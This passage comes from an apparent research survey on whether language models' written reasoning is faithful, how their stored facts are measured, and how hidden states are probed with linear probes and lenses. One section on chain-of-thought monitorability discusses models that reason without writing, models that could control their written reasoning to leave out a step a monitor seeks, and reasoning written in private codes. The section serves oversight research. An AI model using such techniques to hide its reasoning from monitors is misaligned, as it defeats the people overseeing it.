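The model had partly worked out the simplest sum while reading the problem, but probes found little sign of the answer. On a two-step version, the best probe accuracy for the answer before writing began was 17.8 or 17.9 percent in six of the nine models tested. The figures are so similar that the probes were probably just guessing the most common digit every time. During writing, probe accuracy for each variable rose a few tokens before the model wrote its value.

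Kudo and colleagues also included a variable that wasn't needed for the answer. No probe for it exceeded 44 percent accuracy, so the model seems to have computed mainly what it needed. Replacing hidden states with those from another problem changed the final answer when done in the written steps but not in the original question. Each step depended mostly on the one before it.

These results are good evidence that the models didn't decide on an answer first and then write a justification. They are less conclusive about whether the hidden states contained any trace of the answer, because the probes were linear and could have missed a non-linear encoding. Kudo and colleagues also chose problems that should require writing, and the examples in the prompt prescribed the steps. Gemma's results on true-or-false deductions suggest that a model may behave differently when it can reach the answer without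 writing.

### Dependence beyond the stated steps

A chain of reasoning also implies which steps support which others. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) tested whether the model actually depends on earlier steps in the way the chain implies. For every step $A_i$, they identified a minimal set of earlier steps, $\sigma(A_i)$, from which it follows, given the question $q$. They did the same for the final answer $Y$. A later step should then depend on its supporting steps and on nothing else in the chain.

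They express dependence as mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing improves the prediction of another. Writing $A_{<i}$ for all the steps before $A_i$ and $A_{\leq n}$ for the whole chain, the total is

$$D = \sum_i I(A_i; A_{<i} \mid q) + I(Y; A_{\leq n} \mid q).$$

The part that goes beyond the supporting steps is

$$D_1 = \sum_i I(A_i; A_{<i} \setminus \sigma(A_i) \mid q, \sigma(A_i)) + I(Y; A_{\leq n} \setminus \sigma(Y) \mid q, \sigma(Y)).$$

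Unfaithfulness is the ratio $D_1/D$, the share of the model's dependence that the stated logic doesn't account for.

Suppose a model writes that spiders spin webs, that ants have six legs and that spiders have eight, and then answers "8". The two sentences about spiders are enough to support the answer. With made-up numbers, the probability of "8" is 0.30 given only the question, 0.80 with the two supporting sentences, and 0.96 when the sentence about ants is included too. For this answer, the unexplained share is $\log(0.96/0.80) / \log(0.96/0.30)$, or about 16 percent. The sentence about ants raised the probability of "8", perhaps by making the model more likely to finish with a number of legs, although the argument doesn't need it. Mutual information averages the logarithms of such ratios over many chains.

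Liu and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from efficiency, which is whether the model depends mainly on steps that lead to the answer. If a model follows an irrelevant detour whose steps depend on one another in the way the text implies, its reasoning is faithful but inefficient.

On mathematical and multi-hop problems, the final answer was consistently more uncertain when more of the dependence behind it was unfaithful. Unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to correctness. This agrees with the results for module networks, whose accuracy was a poor guide to what the modules did. Developers therefore can't assume that a more accurate model has more faithful reasoning. Uncertainty doesn't reveal which chains are unfaithful either, because an answer may also be uncertain when the question is hard or ambiguous. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models to improve both properties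 without reducing accuracy, so unfaithful dependence doesn't seem to be necessary for good answers.

However, every term in the measure is conditioned on the question, so the measure covers only dependence on earlier steps. If a planted hint in the question determines the answer and the reasoning never mentions it, the hint adds nothing to $D_1$. If the answer is already determined before the model writes its reasoning, $D$ may be small for that answer, but the ratio can still look good. Hint tests and corruption tests are still needed for these cases.

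### Reasoning that newer models don't write down

Developers are interested in these tests partly because, if a model plans something harmful in writing, a person or another model can read the plan and intervene. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that this kind of monitoring was promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness because a monitor only has to identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour. This may be possible even if the written reasoning leaves out much of the computation.

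By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting that their newer models could do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. According to the same update, OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has responded by focusing more on tools that inspect hidden states directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar trend in the institute's pre-release tests of models.

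OpenAI researchers have linked this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing when their base model has a lower perplexity. This is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

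where $x_t$ is the $t$-th of $N$ tokens and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Pretraining exists to reduce this number, so if the relationship holds, ordinary progress in pretraining will also increase the amount of reasoning that models can leave unwritten.

Some changes of architecture had the same effect. One candidate is the looped transformer, which gains extra steps of computation without extra text by passing its hidden states through the same layers several times. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects evidence for the link with perplexity. In the post, draganover calls on all the leading laboratories to publish how their models' unwritten reasoning varies with perplexity.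 Such comparisons would be useful, but models with lower perplexity often also differ in size and training data, so a correlation between models can't by itself isolate the cause.

Wang and colleagues also examined how well a model can control what its written reasoning looks like. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could both increase this control. A model with more control could, in principle, leave out a step that a monitor is looking for. Wang and colleagues call this ability, and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning when it is free to, and a model that can control its reasoning may have no tendency to disguise it.

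The transformer architecture also gives a reason to expect some reasoning to stay in the text on hard tasks. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before it produces a token. After writing an intermediate result, it can take that result as input at the first layer and continue. A problem with enough dependent steps should therefore require the model to write out intermediate results or carry them forward some other way.

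The arithmetic experiments fit this argument because the models computed their answers while writing. The tests of immediate answers also fit it, since accuracy fell steeply as the number of hops grew. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer written reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and that monitors do better when they read the reasoning than when they see only a model's actions. These results don't show that a monitor will catch every dangerous plan, because a plan may need only a few steps.

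The best models can also complete more steps without writing than GPT-4 could, and looping the layers could raise the limit further. Even when a task requires a model to write, the model doesn't have to use plain English. If training rewards only the final answer, the model can write in any code it can read back, just as a recoded network still answers correctly. Pretraining on human text makes ordinary language likely, though, and the arithmetic models did write the values they computed.

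## Recovering stored facts by questioning the model

Measuring the compositionality gap requires knowing which single facts a model has stored. The most direct test is to question the model, but this can produce two kinds of error. When asked how many legs a spider has, a model may guess eight without having stored the fact, or it may answer six because it failed to retrieve the right number. Methods that measure parametric knowledge from a model's answers mostly reduce one of these errors, and often increase the other.

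### Fill-in-the-blank prompts

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, one of the earliest widely used tests. LAMA uses facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and has one template for each relation. Here the model must complete "Dante was born in ___", and it passes if it ranks "Florence" above every other word in a vocabulary of about 21,000.

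The best model was BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. On facts from Wikidata, its top prediction was right 32.3 percent of the time, but accuracy varied greatly with the kind of relation.

| Kind of relation | Facts | Always guessing the most common objects | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (a country and its capital) | 937 | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one (many people share a birthplace) | 20,006 | 23.9% | 34.2% |
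| Many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0% | 24.3% |

Petroni and colleagues argued that such scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different template sometimes worked better. The scoring was also strict. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT's first choice, "dogs", counted as wrong because the expected word was "dog". The right object was among BERT's top ten choices in about 60 percent of cases. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) put a few examples of the same relation before the blank, and this alone improved predictions drastically.

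However, the score is a lower bound only if the right answers come from stored facts. A model can guess from the name that Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was probably born in Italy, which narrows down his birthplace. BERT gave Rome and Florence, the correct answer, about the same probability. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reviews tests in which BERT guessed answers from superficial cues in the wording, and others in which its accuracy fell sharply after researchers added an irrelevant statement or a negation. On many-to-many relations, BERT did barely better than a system that ignores the subject.

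### Prompts that learn the answers

Researchers next searched for better prompts automatically. One method replaces the words around the subject with vectors, then uses gradients to adjust the vectors, but not the model's parameters, until the model predicts the right objects for a training set of facts. Zhong and colleagues (2021) used this method to recover a further 6.4 percent of the facts in LAMA.

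Zhong and colleagues also found that some of the improvement from optimised prompts did not come from facts stored in the model. Training a prompt on a set of facts can encode which objects are common in that set, and the prompt can then steer the model towards those objects. To test for this, they trained prompts on models with randomly initialised parameters. These models store no facts, so any correct answers beyond chance must come from the prompt's training.

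Suppose a test asks for the native language of 100 people, 60 of whom speak French (the numbers are made up). A pretrained model gets 50 right with a handwritten prompt and 75 with an optimised one. The optimised prompt hasn't necessarily uncovered 25 more facts, because an optimised prompt can score 60 on a random model just by making it answer "French" every time. This control shows how much of a score could come from the prompt, but not how much did, so subtracting 60 from 75 doesn't give the number of facts the pretrained model knows. It may really have known the language of many of the French speakers.

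### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A single answer reveals little about a model that finds several answers plausible. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore scored many candidate answers to each question. They define a model's knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher score. If $A$ is the set of right answers to a question $q$, $B$ is the set of plausible wrong ones and $S$ is the score, then

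$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,b)],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, whereas an internal score can also use its hidden states. For the internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

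One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how three of the scores ranked the answers for Gemma-2-9B.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is right | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
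| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K_q$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so this ranking scores 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers first and scores 8/8, even though it gives each a probability below one half. This is possible because $K_q$ depends only on the order of the answers, not on whether the probe would accept them. A random order would put both right answers first one time in 15, so a perfect score on one question is weak evidence.

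The full experiment had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it. For all three models and all four relations, the probe had a higher average $K$ than any external score they tried. The relative difference averaged 40 percent, but it was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

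Repeated sampling is of limited help because the sampled answers do not always include the reference answer. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the reference answer had always been among the samples.

Some of the gap may come from training, as with optimised prompts, because the probe had about 2,000 training questions on the same four relations and the external scores had none. However, the probe learned from right answers that the model gave as its first choice and wrong answers sampled at high temperature. Any bias from this training should have made the probe favour answers the model was likely to give, so such a bias wouldn't easily explain why the probe gave high ranks to answers the model never gave.

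Even so, the probe scores an answer it is given. It shows that the hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, which is closer to recognition than to recall.

### Missing facts and failed recall

When a model gets a fact wrong, developers need to know whether it never stored the fact or stored it but can't retrieve it. A larger model or more training data may help in the first case, but the second calls for better retrieval. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two using only the model's answers, so that they could include models whose weights are secret.

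One study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In its terms, a model has encoded a fact if it can complete the original passage, cut off just before the answer, or answer a question placed after that passage. The model knows the fact if it can answer four questions without the passage. Two are direct, such as where Oasis played their first show, and two are reversed, such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model answers each question eight times, and more than half of the gradable answers must be correct.

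| Profile | Encoded | Known without written reasoning | Known with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without written reasoning and 11 or 12 percent with it. Among the Gemma 3 models, increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters reduced encoding failures from 85 to 23 percent, while recall failures became more common. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now recall rather than storage.

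Part of the difference comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 0.9 probability of passing each test, it would count as having encoded $1 - 0.1^2$, or 99 percent, of the facts and as knowing only $0.9^4$, or 66 percent. Results for the same fact are probably correlated, which would make this effect smaller, but the two percentages still aren't directly comparable. The passage, which averages more than 100 words, may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that the passage didn't give away and turned off written reasoning for this test to make inference less likely.

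Comparisons between facts avoid some of these problems. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least viewed. It could directly recall 84.6 percent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the encoded obscure ones. The stricter test can exaggerate this gap too, but the result suggests that many errors about obscure topics aren't simply due to missing facts.

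Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when the question was direct and 74 percent when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any model. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But if "Oasis" is among the options, a model can use the direct association by starting from Oasis and checking whether it leads to the Boardwalk. Models may also store a fact differently for different types of question, which these tests can't detect.

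### How written reasoning helps recall

In the same experiments, written reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 20 percent of facts they hadn't encoded. A question about a single fact has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why written reasoning should help. To find the cause, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in the same models and changed what the reasoning contained (*Thinking to Recall*, 2026).

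One test replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole gain. More filler helped up to a point (about 2,000 tokens on the first set), after which performance declined.

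Real reasoning gave accuracies of 27.9 and 56.9 percent, so filler accounted for most of the improvement on a single attempt. Gekhman and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, for up to 100 samples. Filler never fully matched real reasoning, and the difference was clearer when the model could make many attempts.

The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning and removed any statement that revealed the answer. They then turned reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. These facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length. For example, without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given the other kings from its earlier reasoning, but named the seventh king when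 given filler.

Recalling false facts can also lead the model to wrong answers. On the first set of questions, 41.4 percent of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, but only 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Much of this gap could arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, a much smaller gap remained. Keeping only the attempts whose facts a search-based checker had verified would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent.

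Written reasoning may help a model recall a fact without being an argument for the answer. A list of kings, for example, may help it find the tenth. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, argue that reasoning for recall needn't be deductive or understandable to people, as long as it brings out the fact. They found that, by default, reasoning models don't reason for recall as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning improves this. A model trained this way could become better at recalling facts while its written reasoning becomes less useful as an explanation.

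### Restricting the possible answers

Some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge are only differences in wording. If the expected answer is "RATP Group", a strict comparison rejects the full name of the same Paris transport company. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by restricting the model's output to names from a list.

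For each question, their system first retrieves candidate answers from a knowledge base and arranges them in a tree of tokens. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the system allows only tokens that continue a name in the tree. If the only candidate beginning with "Paris" is "Paris Saint-Germain FC", the model has to complete that name once it has written "Paris". A separator token lets the model give several answers, for instance when asked which teams Lionel Messi has played for.

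On 19,137 questions from the knowledge base YAGO, the restriction raised Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score from 32.3 to 46.0. The restricted 8-billion-parameter version scored 33.0, slightly above the unrestricted 70B model. On a second, more specialised set of questions, the restriction raised the 70B model's score from 8.7 to 32.0.

El Hamdani and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that ordinary tests underestimate parametric knowledge. But the candidates are all the objects the knowledge base lists for the relation, so they always include the right answer. The list also rules out answers of the wrong type and forces a choice where the model would otherwise have answered "I don't know". When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, for example, the unrestricted model answered "marble", and the restricted one gave the expected "Tuckahoe marble". The model may have stored the specific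 type of marble, or the list may have left few other ways to continue the answer. Grading the unrestricted answers with a judge that accepts synonyms would help separate the effect of wording from the help the list provides.

### Predicting answers to questions nobody asked

A fixed set of questions covers only what its designers thought to ask. To build GPTKB, Hu and colleagues instead used GPT-4o-mini's answers to choose the next questions. They prompted the model for facts about one entity in the form of subject, relation and object, then did the same for each new entity among the objects, and repeated the process. For example, if an answer mentioned Manchester, they later prompted the model for facts about Manchester. Afterwards, they merged different names for the same thing. The resulting collection has more than 100 million facts about some 2.9 million entities.

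This covers far more than LAMA did, but it records the model's answers, including the wrong ones. If an answer includes an invented person, the next prompt will be about that person and may produce more inventions. A fact's absence is also weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it, because the model may have left it out of a long list or may need a more specific question to retrieve it.

Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, tried to predict what a language model knows without asking it about every fact. They sampled true statements from a knowledge base and, for each one, randomly chose whether to ask the model if it was true or if it was false. They counted a statement as known if the model gave the right yes-or-no answer. They then used a separate embedding model $\mathcal{E}$ to turn each statement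 $f$ into a vector, and trained weights $W$ so that $W^\top \mathcal{E}(f)$ predicted whether the language model knew the statement. The same weights can then be applied to statements the language model has not been asked about.

Predictions from the embedding model Linq were 91.1 percent accurate for GPT-4o-mini on facts from DBpedia, compared with 66.7 percent for always predicting the more common outcome. On facts from YAGO, accuracy was 68.6 percent against a baseline of 52.9 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B on YAGO, it was 65.2 percent, below the baseline of 68.0 percent.

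The high DBpedia figures may be misleading. Three other embedding models all had an accuracy of exactly 90.42 percent for GPT-4o-mini, as would happen if each gave the same prediction for every statement. In that case, the true baseline would be about 90 percent. The area under the ROC curve is more informative here because constant predictions, like random guesses, score only 0.5. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. With Linq, it was 0.85 on DBpedia and 0.83 on YAGO for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.82 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The predictions are therefore better than guessing, though how much better depends on the model and the facts.

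They also inherit the errors of the original questions. A model that guesses will answer about half of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and those facts count as known. Sharma and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's answers were almost random in this test, and no embedding model could predict them.

### Estimating a model's size from what it can recall

*Physics of Language Models* estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Storing a founding year that could be any of 500 takes about 9 bits, which would use the capacity of four or five parameters. Li (2026) reasoned in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the number of obscure facts a model can recall should therefore indicate its size, even if its developer does not disclose it.

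Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, many about founding years or little-known computer scientists. Li gave the test to 93 models of known size and fitted a line relating accuracy $A$ to the number of parameters $N$, then inverted it to estimate the size of other models:

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta, \qquad \hat N = 10^{(A - \beta)/\alpha}.$$

The slope $\alpha$ is about 0.159, so a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy. An error of only five points in accuracy therefore changes the estimated size by a factor of $10^{0.05/0.159}$, or about two. When Li left out each known model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86 percent within a factor of three.

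Estimates for closed models have been much less stable. The first version of the work, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two main problems. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code set negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more often, and flattened the fitted line, so a high score produced a very large size estimate. About 9 percent of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, often because several researchers shared a name.

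Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC treat this as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as a better estimate. Li replied with results for different scoring rules and sets of reference models, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for GPT-5.5. He agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This is largely an extrapolation, because only two of the reference models are around or above 1 trillion.

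Refusals can distort the results even more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent and the later Claude Sonnet 4 only 51.1 percent. On the fifth tier, the older model declined to answer 15 percent of the questions and the newer one 85 percent. Taken literally, the scores would imply that the newer model is more than 20 times smaller. Li attributes most of the difference in scores to the refusals and treats the size estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds, though the test can't show how many of the refused questions a model could have answered.

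A comparison among models of known size is more reliable. Among open models of a given size released between 2023 and 2026, newer ones did not do clearly better on Li's questions than older ones, although they did much better on reasoning benchmarks. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated this analysis with several controls, with and without the scoring error, and got the same result each time.

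## Reading intermediate results from hidden states

Questioning a model can show that it has stored both facts behind a two-hop question, but not that it identified the bridge entity while answering, such as the spider when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To look for the bridge entity, researchers read the model's hidden states while it processes the question. Their simplest tools consist of a single matrix, and the most complex are complete language models. A complex tool can find information that a simple one misses, but it can also add information that the hidden state didn't contain.

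### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe computes $\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$ from a hidden state $h$, learning the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ from labelled hidden states. To look for the spider, a researcher could collect descriptions of animals, label each with the animal it refers to, and train a probe to predict the label from the hidden state at the end of the description. If the probe succeeds, the model may have identified the animals, or the hidden state may only record that a description contained the word "webs", and the probe may have learned from its labels to associate webs with spiders.

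Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For the linear probe, this is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0.

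| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer made it more selective, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not consistently help. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is present.

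Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they give a word such as "love" the same random tag every time, although it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the control task a poor imitation of a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Hidden states that identify words clearly could also make random tags easier to learn, so selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe.

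For the spider probe, a matching control would assign each description a random animal. Testing the probe on descriptions unlike those in its training data would also be useful, because a memorised link between webs and spiders wouldn't help with "the animal that frightened Miss Muffet".

The right control depends on what other information a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from written reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on these shuffled labels. The real probes had a higher area under the ROC curve than the controls, by 0.284 on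 average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had found something beyond position.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A lens doesn't need labelled examples. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own last step to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h)).$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies just before the unembedding matrix $W_U$.

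Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the vocabulary has three words. The rows of $W_U$ are (2, 0) for "spider", (0, 2) for "eight" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the". Leaving out the rescaling, the lens gives these probabilities for two made-up states:

| Hidden state | "spider" | "eight" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, (1.5, 0.2) | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Last layer, (0.5, 2.0) | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

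A researcher would see the word "spider" appear in the middle layers and then be replaced by the answer. Since the lens isn't trained on labels, training can't have taught it to link webs with spiders. But it assumes that the middle layers represent words in the same way as the last layer. If the middle layers use different directions, the lens can return unrelated words even when the model has identified the spider. It also reads one token at a time, so a name of several tokens, such as Stevie Wonder, may appear only as "Stevie".

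Belrose and colleagues addressed the mismatch between layers in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Their lens adds a learned matrix and offset for each layer $\ell$,

$$\text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)),$$

and training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens better at predicting the output from an early layer, but it can also make the lens skip the intermediate result.

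In the toy example, the final output is "eight". The logit lens gives "eight" a probability of only 0.06 at the middle layer, for a loss of $-\log 0.06$, or about 2.8. A tuned lens can reduce this loss by learning a matrix that moves the "spider" coordinate into the "eight" coordinate. The middle state (1.5, 0.2) then becomes (0, 1.7), and "eight" gets a probability of 0.90, for a loss of about 0.1. The lens now predicts the result of the second hop and gives "spider" very little probability.

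A real tuned lens trains on ordinary text, in which many different words can follow a mention of a spider. One matrix per layer can't complete every possible second hop, so some bridge entities should remain visible. Still, nothing in the training objective rewards the lens for showing them. (The lens that found "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a different one, the Jacobian lens, which the next section covers.)

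### Linear relation maps

Hernandez and colleagues, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), looked for a matrix that represents a single relation. Let $s$ be the hidden state at a subject, such as "France", and $o$ the later hidden state from which the model predicts the object, "Paris". For some relations,

$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

Fitting such a large matrix directly would take a great many labelled facts. Hernandez and colleagues needed only a few because they derived $W$ from the model itself. For a given relation, the model already computes some function $o = F(s)$. They calculated the matrix of derivatives of $o$ with respect to $s$ for a few known facts, averaged these matrices to get $W$, and averaged $o - Ws$ to get $b$. The map can then extrapolate to new subjects, for instance from a few countries and their capitals to other countries.

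In one dimension, this replaces a curve with its tangent. If $F(s) = s^2$ and the known fact is at $s = 2$, then $W = 4$ and $b = -4$. At $s = 2.1$ the map gives 4.4, close to the true value of 4.41, but at $s = 4$ it gives 12 instead of 16. A linear map therefore works only if the model's computation for the relation is close to linear across the subjects of interest.

The maps reproduced the model's predictions well for a variety of factual, commonsense and linguistic relations but failed for others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. In many cases the model predicted the right object but no linear map recovered it, so a failed map is poor evidence that the model lacks a fact.

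The maps can also recover facts that the model fails to state. Hernandez and colleagues used prompts that misled the model into naming a wrong object, but applying the map to the subject's hidden state often still ranked the right object highly. This is better evidence of stored knowledge than a correct guess would be, because the model had named a different object. But the map can still rely on associations, such as the one between Italian names and Rome.

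### The two hops of a question

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used the logit lens to look for both hops in LLaMA-2 models. One of their 45,595 prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To measure how strongly the model recalled the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, they used the lens's log probability for the first token of his name at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'".

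To test the first hop, they changed the description so it no longer referred to Stevie Wonder. One change replaced the song with "Thriller", and another replaced "the singer" with "a plagiarist". If the model identifies the singer, the original description should give his name a higher probability than the altered one does. Replacing "the singer" is the stricter test because the description still mentions "Superstition", so a simple association between the song and Stevie Wonder would affect both versions.

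For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt, $p_2$, with those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", $p_1$. Their consistency score is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions are more alike. They calculated whether nudging the hidden state towards a stronger recall of Stevie Wonder would raise this score. The test works even if the model is wrong about his mother, because it compares two of the model's own predictions.

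The table shows how often each test came out as expected at the best layer. Chance is 50 percent.

| Model | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Yang and colleagues find substantial evidence for the first hop and moderate evidence for the second. Only the first hop became more common in larger models, which they suggest could explain why some earlier studies found that the compositionality gap did not shrink as models grew.

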